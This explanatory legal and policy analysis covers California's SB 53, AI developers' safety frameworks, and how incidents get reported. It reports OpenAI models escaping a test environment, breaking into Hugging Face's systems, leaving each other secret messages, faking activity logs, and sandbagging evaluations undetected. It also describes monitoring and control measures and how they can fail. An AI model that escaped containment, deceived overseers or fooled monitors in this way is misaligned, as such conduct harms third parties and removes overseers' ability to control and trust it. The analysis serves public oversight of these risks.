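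These results don't prove that the model met OpenAI's definition, which requires enough autonomy to carry out something like a serious cyberattack from start to finish. The model solved none of the multi-stage hacking scenarios that the security firm Irregular used to test planning and recovery from mistakes. That is probably the best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. The model also failed an OpenAI simulation that required it to evade a network's defences.

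OpenAI applied different standards of proof to the two capabilities. It rated GPT-5.3-Codex High for hacking because it could not rule that level out, but it treated the model as lacking long-range autonomy because it had no evidence of that capability. If OpenAI had been equally cautious about autonomy, the model would have needed the safeguards even under OpenAI's own reading of the framework.

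OpenAI did have some protection in place. It had monitored its staff's AI agents for five months and believed the results showed a low tendency towards misalignment. But the monitoring reviewed actions only after they had happened, and OpenAI wrote that this would not be adequate for the formal safeguards report its framework describes. It also reported that Apollo Research, an outside tester, had found low rates of covert deception but a strong ability to sabotage AI research when instructed. These findings might have supported a different claim under the appendix, that the model's values were sufficiently well aligned, but OpenAI argued instead that the safeguards weren't required.

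### Objections and the state's response

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous to me" and that OpenAI seemed to be calling the criteria ambiguous "rather than admit they didn't follow their plan or update it before the release". Encode was one of the bill's three sponsors, according to a California State Assembly analysis, so it was not a neutral observer. But Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a piece for the Midas Project, reports that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also thought the wording was clear.

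The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the launch. This objection holds even if OpenAI was right about what it originally meant, because SB 53 has a procedure for amending a framework. Readers of the published version could not have known about an unwritten condition until OpenAI relied on it.

If a court found the wording ambiguous, it would have trouble deciding which side to favour. Judges often interpret an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, which would help the state. They are also reluctant to punish anyone under a rule too vague to give fair warning, which would help OpenAI. These principles seldom conflict in penalty cases because the government normally writes the rule, but under SB 53 the defendant writes it. A judge might have little sympathy for a company that says its own framework didn't give it fair warning, but the law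 contains no rule for how courts should interpret a framework.

The case also depends on OpenAI using the Preparedness Framework to comply with SB 53, since the law lets a company write a separate document for that purpose. The Midas Project treated the framework as legally binding, and OpenAI's reported reply addressed its wording, not its legal status. If OpenAI had designated another document, the state would first have to find a similar promise there.

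The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was "committed to enforcing the laws of our state", but would not confirm or deny an investigation. Lawyers can compare the framework with the system card, but someone has to judge whether a command-line benchmark provides any useful evidence about long-range autonomy. The office may not have had the staff to settle that technical question quickly. Hirst and Hossain report in *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* that Attorney General Rob Bonta had announced plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

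### Enforcement after the July breach

By early December 2026, the attorney general appeared not to have announced any SB 53 penalty over GPT-5.3-Codex. The argument about the framework had resumed in July, after newer OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has crossed its own red lines* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, as saying that the model behind the breach "clearly has long-range autonomy" and asking where the safeguards were. The breach weakens OpenAI's main reason for not applying the safeguards to the newer models, though it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February.

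Several safety experts went further and argued that the models had reached Critical, which would have obliged OpenAI to halt their development. OpenAI had rated one of the two, GPT-5.6, as High, and did not answer Nolan's questions about whether either model met the Critical standard. Johnston thought the models had probably reached it but acknowledged that the wording left room for argument. One version of the Critical test requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and a successful attack on one company might not be enough. The other requires a new strategy against a hardened target, and OpenAI could dispute how new the strategy was and how well defended the target was. The framework doesn't define any of these terms.

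The state opened a formal investigation of the breach in August. Attorney General Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI on 29 September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (30 September 2026), and sued the company on 16 November. The caption of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, not SB 53. However, the complaint alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and misled the public about its safeguards.

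Bonta may still be able to use SB 53 in this case, because California's unfair competition law covers business practices that violate other statutes. The older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53, whose only stated sanction for breaking a framework is a fine. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly risky ones. OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. If the case succeeds, published frameworks may prove more useful to the state as evidence of what a company told the public than as rules with their own penalty.

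### The advantage of promising less

SB 53 penalises a company for breaking its promises but not for making weak ones. Suppose two developers release equally dangerous models without outside testing. One had promised outside testing for every such model, while the other had promised only to "consider" it where appropriate. Only the first has clearly broken the law. It could avoid breaking the law again by improving its testing or by weakening its promise, and weakening the promise is usually cheaper.

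A precise threshold can embarrass the company that chose it, because almost anyone can compare it with a model's score. Gallagher reports that in August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply to a model designed for coding. SB 53 was not yet in force, but a similar release today could lead to a lawsuit.

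Google had more room to interpret its framework, in which it promised new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released an updated reasoning mode, Deep Think, that scored 84.6 per cent on a difficult reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro, which Google named as the underlying model, had scored 31.1 per cent on the same test. Google first told the Midas Project that the older model's evaluations still applied, and later added that it had run further safety tests. More than doubling a score looks like a material increase, but Google could reply that one reasoning test is weak evidence about dangerous capabilities.

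Gallagher reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, which defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them. The company's more detailed promises remained in a voluntary policy, where they are harder to enforce. Gallagher regards this as an attempt to minimise the company's legal commitments. A more charitable explanation is that a company may want to set itself ambitious goals without risking a fine each time it falls short.

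Voluntary policies may still be partly covered by SB 53. The law defines a frontier AI framework by its content, not its title, so the attorney general could argue that a detailed voluntary policy counts as one. The law also forbids misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they concern. If a company told the public it was following a voluntary policy when it wasn't, it could face a penalty for the statement.

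Companies have a similar incentive to rate their models low, because a developer has to apply fewer safeguards if it rates a model just below the High threshold than if it rates the same model just above it. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because a high rating could force a slowdown while competitors carried on. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements.

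OpenAI resisted this pressure in one respect by rating GPT-5.3-Codex High without conclusive evidence. That caution also exposed it to the Midas Project's complaint, because the disputed line in the framework would not have applied if OpenAI had decided that the evidence fell short of High. A law that makes a cautious rating legally riskier than an optimistic one could discourage such caution.

### Publicity and the record

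Defenders of SB 53 can point out that a company that breaks a promise risks public criticism as well as a fine. The Midas Project built its case from documents that OpenAI had published, and reporters, former employees and the law's sponsors were soon discussing one line of a table. Vague promises can attract criticism too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) urged Anthropic to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk, while praising its framework as comparatively detailed. Public criticism probably matters more to a company that sells itself as careful than to one that doesn't, and it's hard to tell how much business any company loses because of it.

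A company under public pressure to take more precautions might also favour stricter rules, because they would make its competitors take the same precautions. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI wanted California to toughen the law, which the company had once opposed.

Gallagher quotes critics of letting AI companies write their own rules, but also presents a defence by Dean Ball, a policy writer who has since joined OpenAI. Ball argues that AI is changing too fast for legislators to choose the right technical standards, and sees an advantage in a law that leaves the choice to technologists. Gallagher agrees that legislators shouldn't write the standards but doesn't want the regulated companies to write them either. Gallagher suggests following American accounting, where an expert non-profit overseen by the SEC sets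 the rules for company accounts. AI has no such body yet, and accountants have had far longer to agree on what they are measuring.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, makes a broader case for SB 53. Companies hold much of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that can inform later rules. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute supplied some of that evidence by revealing that a leading developer had made an important safeguard depend, by its own reading, on a capability it had no robust way to measure. A legislature could respond with a fairly narrow amendment requiring a company to have an adequate test for a capability before it skips a safeguard on the ground that a model lacks that capability.

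The approach is weaker on verification. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company uses outside assessors, but it doesn't require the company to hire any. Before GPT-5.3-Codex launched, nobody outside OpenAI had to confirm that it lacked long-range autonomy.

The public record also depends on companies staying frank. Most of the evidence against OpenAI came from its own system card, where the company admitted that it had no robust test of autonomy and that its monitoring would not satisfy a formal safeguards report. A cautious lawyer might want to leave such admissions out of the next system card. The ban on misleading statements limits what a company can hide, but it doesn't clearly require a company to disclose that its monitoring falls short of a standard it believes doesn't apply. SB 53 ties penalties to the severity of the violation and offers no reduction for candour, so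 any leniency for honest disclosure depends largely on the attorney general.

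## Who may rewrite the tiers after they bind

SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own frontier AI framework but lets it rewrite that framework without anyone's approval. The developer must review the framework at least once a year. If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The statute therefore makes a dynamic reference to an outside document that the regulated company writes.

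Under the rule, a large developer that deletes a material sentence from its framework without explanation is now breaking the law. It also can't excuse a past violation by amending the framework. If it released a model in March without a test it had promised, deleting the promise in April would not cure the violation.

But the justification doesn't have to be good. A developer could write that a safeguard had become too expensive, or that a competitor had dropped it, and satisfy the rule as long as this was honest. Because the 30 days start when the developer makes the change, it could also raise a threshold on 1 March, release a model the next day that would have crossed the old threshold, and publish the new version on 31 March. The ban on misleading statements might prohibit this, but the amendment rule would not. California's motor vehicle department, by comparison, took a year to change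 its definition of an autonomous vehicle.

### OpenAI's second framework

In February, when the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its Preparedness Framework, it was unclear whether SB 53 made that document binding. On 28 May OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for legal purposes, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It is now the company's official framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework required under the EU's Code of Practice. OpenAI is keeping the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

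The legal framework describes dangerous capabilities in words similar to the Preparedness Framework's, and its Tier 3 for cyber offence repeats the latter's Critical threshold almost exactly. But it uses SB 53's measure of catastrophe, which is much lower than the Preparedness Framework's.

The two frameworks differ more in what a tier requires of OpenAI. The Preparedness Framework lists safeguards for each tier, including the protection against misalignment that the Midas Project thought OpenAI had omitted. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises only not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable" levels, and OpenAI decides what is acceptable. The legal framework mostly covers models that OpenAI has released to outside users, and it doesn't include the promise at the centre of the February dispute.

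If OpenAI weakened the Preparedness Framework but left its legal framework unchanged, it could argue that SB 53's amendment rule didn't require it to publish its reasons. The attorney general could reply that the rule covers both documents, since OpenAI wrote that they "together describe OpenAI's practices". No court appears to have considered the question.

OpenAI's lawyers oversee changes to the legal framework. They present material changes to a board committee and to the directors of OpenAI's Irish company "for oversight". OpenAI publishes a change log explaining its reasons within 30 days.

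The EU's Code has already brought the persuasion category, which OpenAI dropped from its Preparedness Framework, back into the legal framework as harmful manipulation, a category the Code makes compulsory. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and defines no tiers for it.

### Astra reaches the Critical tier

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the Critical tier in cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training.

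OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August 2026, reported that after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, the company stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it checked. Staff were expected to pause the work if they could not show within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false.

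In the same post, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that models were approaching or reaching critical thresholds that mostly dated from 2023. It was also somewhat unclear who would revise the framework. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, described a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, a claim OpenAI disputed.

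On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating. The company had tested the model on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs on web pages. Astra exploited them far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two flaws nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and ran commands on the host computer. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

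OpenAI could have defended a lower rating, because one version of the Critical test requires exploits in "many" hardened critical systems, and the expert tests OpenAI described covered only one browser and one operating system. It chose the stricter reading even though doing so caused delays and extra costs. This counts against the suspicion that companies always rate their models as low as the wording allows.

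The rating didn't delay the release for long. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after its first announcement. The framework halts development of a Critical model until OpenAI has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard, but it doesn't define that standard. OpenAI worked out the safeguards in August, when the model already existed, and then judged them sufficient. It did this without changing the framework, so a rule about amendments would not have applied.

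*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 commentary, pointed out this gap when the current version came out. It welcomed the attention to misaligned models inside the company but objected that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. For that reason, it said the framework was not "much of a commitment".

The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers. On a set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also added filters outside the model and extended its monitoring for misaligned behaviour to outside customers whenever Astra used tools.

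OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledged a weakness in the monitoring. Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its visible reasoning, and it could underperform on an evaluation without being caught when testers told it to. OpenAI stressed that it had mostly seen such evasion under instruction and that Astra broke safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, tiers depend on tests of what a model can do, and if later models can deliberately fail those tests without detection, a low rating will be weaker evidence of low capability.

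Much of this information came out earlier than the law required. SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, but the Legislature exempted those summaries from the public records law. OpenAI could have withheld Astra's rating from the public until the release.

By early December OpenAI did not appear to have published the new Preparedness Framework, so there are no new thresholds to compare with the old ones. OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, that it was still "working on a framework to codify these practices", which include a structured argument that a training run is safe enough to continue. The posts from 7 October to 9 November on OpenAI's *Safety* news page don't include a new framework either.

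OpenAI has therefore also yet to deliver the clarification it promised in February. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the framework required safeguards for internal use "given Astra's cyber capabilities and ability to act autonomously". This fits the company's February reading, but ten months after the dispute, the published line in the framework still has no condition about autonomy.

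### Earlier revisions

Since the start of 2025, OpenAI has changed its framework, Anthropic has changed its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind has changed its Frontier Safety Framework.

| Revision | Added or tightened | Loosened or dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended security levels for each threshold; an approach to deceptive models | A separate threshold for models that can acquire resources and run copies of themselves |
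| Anthropic, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes; two levels for automating AI research | No major change |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards against misalignment during internal use | Persuasion category; Low and Medium tiers; ban on releasing models above Medium |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | No major change | Protection against theft by sophisticated insiders at the security level its next model needed |
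| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A threshold for harmful manipulation; safety reviews before large internal deployments of models that could greatly speed up AI research | No major change |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Regular public risk reports, some with outside review | Promise to stop training if safeguards were not ready |

In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it revised the framework to focus more sharply on the most important risks and set clearer requirements for reducing them. It planned to handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations. *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a commentary, objected that the old Critical threshold for persuasion described something no society could cope with, even with warning. It added that a preparedness framework exists to track dangers long before they become problems.

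The change to the release rule mattered more for Astra. As Goldman and Kahn reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025), OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a medium risk. The old rule measured risk after safeguards, so OpenAI might still have been able to release Astra in 2026. But it would have had to state publicly that the safeguards brought a model with Critical abilities down to Medium. Under the current wording, it only has to find that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which is harder for outsiders to dispute.

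The 2025 revision also allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, confirm that the risks have shifted and keep its own protections stronger than the competitor's. Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 version that its adoption of the safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones.

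Anthropic's May 2025 change is the clearest case of a company narrowing a security requirement shortly before having to meet it. Its next model, Claude Opus 4, was about to be the first to need a stricter level of security against model theft. Eight days before the release, Anthropic changed the requirement so that this level no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with access to the systems that run the model. It presented the change as a matter of scope. The change may be sensible, since a determined employee is much harder to stop than an outsider, but it would have been more convincing if Anthropic had made it a year earlier.

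Anthropic's February 2026 revision was larger. Since 2023, the company had promised not to train more capable models unless it had adequate safeguards. It replaced this promise with public goals and regular risk reports. It said that dangerous capabilities had proved hard to measure, that governments had not passed the rules it had hoped for, and that stopping alone would leave less careful developers in the lead. Only the first reason concerns evidence about risk. The others concern the disadvantage of making a promise that nobody else makes, which is a real consideration but doesn't make the models safer.

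Some revisions fit the kinder interpretation. Google DeepMind's new threshold for manipulation gave the company more to test and no obvious commercial benefit, and Anthropic's March 2025 change created new levels above the ones its models had reached. Both companies had learned something about which dangers to track. (Google DeepMind's addition also came two months after the EU's Code made manipulation one of its four compulsory risks, so the credit may not belong entirely to voluntary learning.)

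OpenAI's 2025 revision is harder to judge. It improved the framework by assessing capability and safeguards separately, because the old score combined them. But it also dropped the ban on releasing anything above Medium, which would soon have forced an awkward decision, because two months later the company was preparing for models to reach High in biology.

Companies probably both learn from experience and favour convenient lessons. Readers of a justification under SB 53 can at least check whether the company cites new evidence about danger, whether it tightened anything in exchange, and how close its next model was to the old threshold. The legislature could make these checks easier by applying a loosened threshold only to models whose training starts after the company publishes the change. Tightened thresholds could still take effect immediately.

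### Proposals to move the drafting

California is considering more thorough changes. In September, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that Governor Gavin Newsom had ordered agencies to draft safety rules that revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024. One of those parts was the power to shut a model down, which LAist called a "kill switch" in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

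California's Government Operations Agency published its recommendations on 18 November, with advice from four outside experts. The state, "not companies themselves", should set baseline standards for all AI companies, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), a press release from the Governor of California. Independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment. The agency also wants wider incident reporting and a power to cap AI systems that design their own successors.

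Under a baseline, a company could add tiers and safeguards of its own, but it couldn't go below the state's minimum by amending its tiers and publishing a justification. These are only recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so a new governor and legislature will have to decide whether to adopt them. If they do, they will have to set the thresholds and decide how many systems count as "many" and how much evidence shows that a model lacks a capability.

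Two laws that Newsom had already signed provide some of the mechanisms. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) analysed the first in July, before its final passage. The version it analysed would create a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditing AI systems. The governor would appoint five members, including two from businesses that develop or deploy AI. The other two would be the attorney general and the president of the state's accountancy board, or people they chose.

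The commission would write minimum standards for assessing whether a system complies with California law, and advanced standards for assessing whether it goes well beyond what the law requires. Auditors with enough expertise could become "independent verification organizations", qualified to assess systems against the advanced standards. The commission would have to review its standards at least once a year.

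AB 1405 covers the auditors. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of an earlier version of the bill, *AB 1405* (2025), describes a system for enrolling auditors with the state and some minimum rules for audits under state law. SB 813 could take effect only if AB 1405 also became law.

Neither measure, as the committees described it, would have stopped a developer from weakening its tiers. The July version of SB 813 created no liability just for failing to meet one of the commission's standards. Auditing compliance with SB 53 is also circular, because the law mainly requires a company to follow its own framework. Suppose a developer promises to test a model with 1,000 simulated attacks and then amends its framework to require 100. An auditor checking legal compliance would look for 100. An advanced standard could require more, but the developer could choose not to be assessed against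 it.

Auditors would help in a case like the February dispute, where the company had to decide whether its own model lacked long-range autonomy. Some developers now accept outside checks. In a June essay quoted in the committee's analysis, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing of models above a compute threshold and for government power to block unsafe releases. Anthropic also proposed that evaluators have no financial interest in the developer, see its unredacted risk report and publish their own review.

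OpenAI has started a voluntary version. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November, announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would evaluate the company's models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI can learn from this before any law requires it, but because the arrangement is voluntary, OpenAI can also end it.

### OpenAI's request for stricter rules

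On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. The company wanted the law to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, and stronger cybersecurity throughout development (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

Darren Kimura, chief executive of AI Squared, a company that works on controlling AI systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could create a "moat" around established firms, because a large company can afford the additional safety staff, monitoring technology and internal committees more easily than a new one. OpenAI had made much the same argument in its 2025 letter to Newsom, writing that "early-stage teams often cannot" absorb compliance costs. Kimura also thought the protections might be necessary.

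The charge is plausible but depends on who the new rules would cover. SB 53's revenue test would exempt the smallest competitors unless legislators widened the law. The rules would mainly put pressure on other large developers that hadn't yet built comparable monitoring. OpenAI had already paid for much of its own system when it asked for the rule.

The request has some merit even if OpenAI's motives were mixed. A company can drop voluntary monitoring by rewriting its own policy, but it would have to persuade the legislature to repeal a legal requirement. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments more broadly to enact safety and security requirements and strengthen them as they learn. Neither proposal, as described, would have the state decide when a model is too dangerous to release.

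### The case for company drafting

The Carnegie report on SB 53 gives the best argument for leaving most of the drafting to companies. Ziosi and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma". If legislators act before they understand a risk, they may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for proof, the harm may happen before they get it. When companies do the drafting, the state can gather evidence in the meantime.

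Astra gives this argument some support. OpenAI began changing its security requirements within a day of deciding that the model might be Critical. A state standard written in 2025 would probably not have specified the detectors OpenAI was using a year later, which inspect a model's internal activity at every step. A regulator that had to approve each new safeguard could easily have slowed the company down.

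But this argument supports letting companies add precautions quickly more than it supports letting them remove precautions quickly, and SB 53's amendment rule treats the two alike. The Carnegie writers also consider the law insufficient. They want California to build up independent evaluation and make sure the government learns enough about serious incidents.

Newsom put the opposing view more bluntly, accusing the federal government of "allowing the fox to guard the henhouse". People also move between the companies and the groups that advise on regulating them. Two of the Carnegie writers have since done so: Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar joined Anthropic, and Michael Chen went to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. These moves show how small the pool of experts is, though they don't discredit the report. If the state starts writing the baseline itself,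 it will have to recruit from the same pool, probably at lower salaries.

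## The Hugging Face breach and the definition of a critical safety incident

SB 53 leaves developers to write their own risk tiers, but the legislature defined the incidents they must report to the state. In July 2026, OpenAI models gained unauthorised access during internal testing to the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI disclosed its models' role on 21 July, though it may have had no legal duty to report the breach to California.

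### The four categories

Developers of frontier models must report any "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 define the term the same way (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

| Category | Harm required | Does the breach fit? |
|---|---|---|
| Theft or alteration of a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised access to them | Death or bodily injury | No |
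| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | No |
| Loss of control of a frontier model | Death or bodily injury | No |
| Deception of the developer by a frontier model | None, but the incident must show materially increased catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Anyone who has a model's weights (its parameters) and enough chips can run the model. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights of OpenAI's best model and nobody was hurt, the theft alone would not be reportable.

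Three of the four categories of critical safety incident apply only after someone has been hurt or the damage is enormous. That is hard to reconcile with the legislature's reasons for the reporting duty. According to the findings in AGORA's copy of SB 53, timely reports let the government respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public.

### Applying the deception category

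The remaining category covers a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to subvert the company's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought the breach might count as deception, because the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen information. But the models may have just used every available means to finish the task. Nobody outside OpenAI yet knew whether the models had tried to hide their actions.

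Later evidence makes it more likely that the agents' conduct involved deception. In late August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, reported that OpenAI's agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Faking a log that staff use to check on an agent comes close to the plain meaning of subverting monitoring. SB 53 doesn't define deception or specify whether a model has to intend it, so OpenAI could still argue that the agents were only trying to score well and didn't aim to mislead the company.

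The evaluation exception is also disputable. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI ran. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. OpenAI had designed the test to measure hacking ability in a closed environment and, as far as Arnold and Llerena knew, had not planned for an attack on a real company. The statute's wording supports their reading, because "this behavior" refers to deceiving the developer, not to hacking in general. KQED's reading would also exempt many accidents before release, when developers constantly run evaluations.

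Arnold and Llerena think the increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest part to prove. The breach injured nobody and did limited financial damage. Better hacking ability could make a catastrophe more likely, but so could most improvements in AI, and the requirement would exclude very little if every such improvement satisfied it.

A court might still reasonably find that the breach revealed a materially greater catastrophic risk. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic only if the harm would come from certain kinds of conduct, including a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight and a model evading its developer's control. The breach involved both on a small scale, which could be evidence of a greater risk of the same conduct on a large scale. The statute doesn't specify a baseline for the increase, and the argument is stronger if the baseline is what OpenAI believed the risk was before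 the test.

California officials took the narrower view. On 10 August Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting, according to Mission Local. Snow spoke before METR and Redwood published their findings, so he may not have known about the faked logs. No court appears to have interpreted the definition, so his statement is the best available guide for other developers.

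### Missing events and missing facts

Some serious events fall outside SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident. Suppose an AI agent breaks into a hospital's computers and copies the patient records, but harms nobody physically. The agent's developer wouldn't have to report this under SB 53 unless the agent had also deceived the developer. Mission Local reports that the law didn't cover incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta entered other organisations' live systems, or one in May in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. California does require hacked companies to disclose data breaches, but they may not know whose model attacked them.

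The deception category has a different problem, which is that a developer may need a long investigation to find out whether it applies. The developer has to reconstruct what the model did, decide whether that was deceptive and judge what it implies about future catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena object that this puts the investigation before the report, when governments require incident reports to learn such facts.

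The reporting procedure adds to the difficulty. The section of SB 53 reproduced by Counsel Stack, a legal research service, requires a report to give "the reasons the incident qualifies as a critical safety incident". The developer must report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident", or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If a company took two months to conclude that its model had deceived it, it could argue that the 15 days began only when it reached that conclusion.

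The developer is also the first to classify its own incident, and it has reasons to be cautious about reporting. A report in the deception category amounts to a written admission that the company's model deceived it and raised the risk of a catastrophe. A company can be fined for failing to report a qualifying incident, but if it has a reasonable argument that an event doesn't qualify, it will be tempted to use that argument.

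Outsiders can't easily correct that judgement. SB 53 lets members of the public report incidents, so Hugging Face could have filed a report. But KQED reports that Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing. The evidence about the logs emerged because OpenAI let investigators in. Mission Local reports that the investigators agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked, and that they studied only 18 days, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May.

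A mandatory report might not have revealed much more. It needs only the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a report would leave open, including how well OpenAI had secured the test environment, how long it took to notice the breach, and whether earlier incidents should have warned it.

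### Where the wording came from

SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, used a different definition. It covered models acting on their own without a user's request, theft or escape of model weights, critical failures of safety controls, and unauthorised use. None of these events had to injure anyone, but each had to increase the risk of a "critical harm". Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the breach. He is probably right that the breach matched the events listed in SB 1047 better, but OpenAI could still have disputed that it increased the risk.

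It isn't clear who drafted the four categories in SB 53. The idea of requiring reports came at least partly from the experts Newsom had asked for advice. According to GovTech, a news site about government technology, the principles in Bommasani and colleagues' report included channels for reporting the effects of models after deployment. Wiener announced in July 2025 that his amendments drew on the group's recommendations (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The experts' interest in deployed models may help explain why the categories fit an accident during testing so badly. But the drafters did consider unreleased models, since they required reports to identify internal use.

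Technology companies may have influenced the incident definition, but this is unproven. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after technology companies lobbied them, but that doesn't show that companies wrote or narrowed the definition. At least one related change made the law broader. In July 2025, the bill defined a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final law lowered the death threshold to 50.

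The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a list much like SB 1047's. The final version, signed in March 2026, replaced the list with California's definition. Illinois adopted the same definition in a law signed on 6 July, ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. New York gave developers 72 hours to report instead of 15 days, but the deadline applies only to events that meet the definition.

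A shared definition means that developers do not have to classify the same accident in three ways, and that a court in one state can learn from a ruling in another. But any gap in the definition also applies in all three states. Once the New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, none of the three laws will require developers to report a theft of model weights that injures nobody. If New York had kept its earlier list, legislators could have compared how two definitions handled the same breach.

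### The case for a narrow definition

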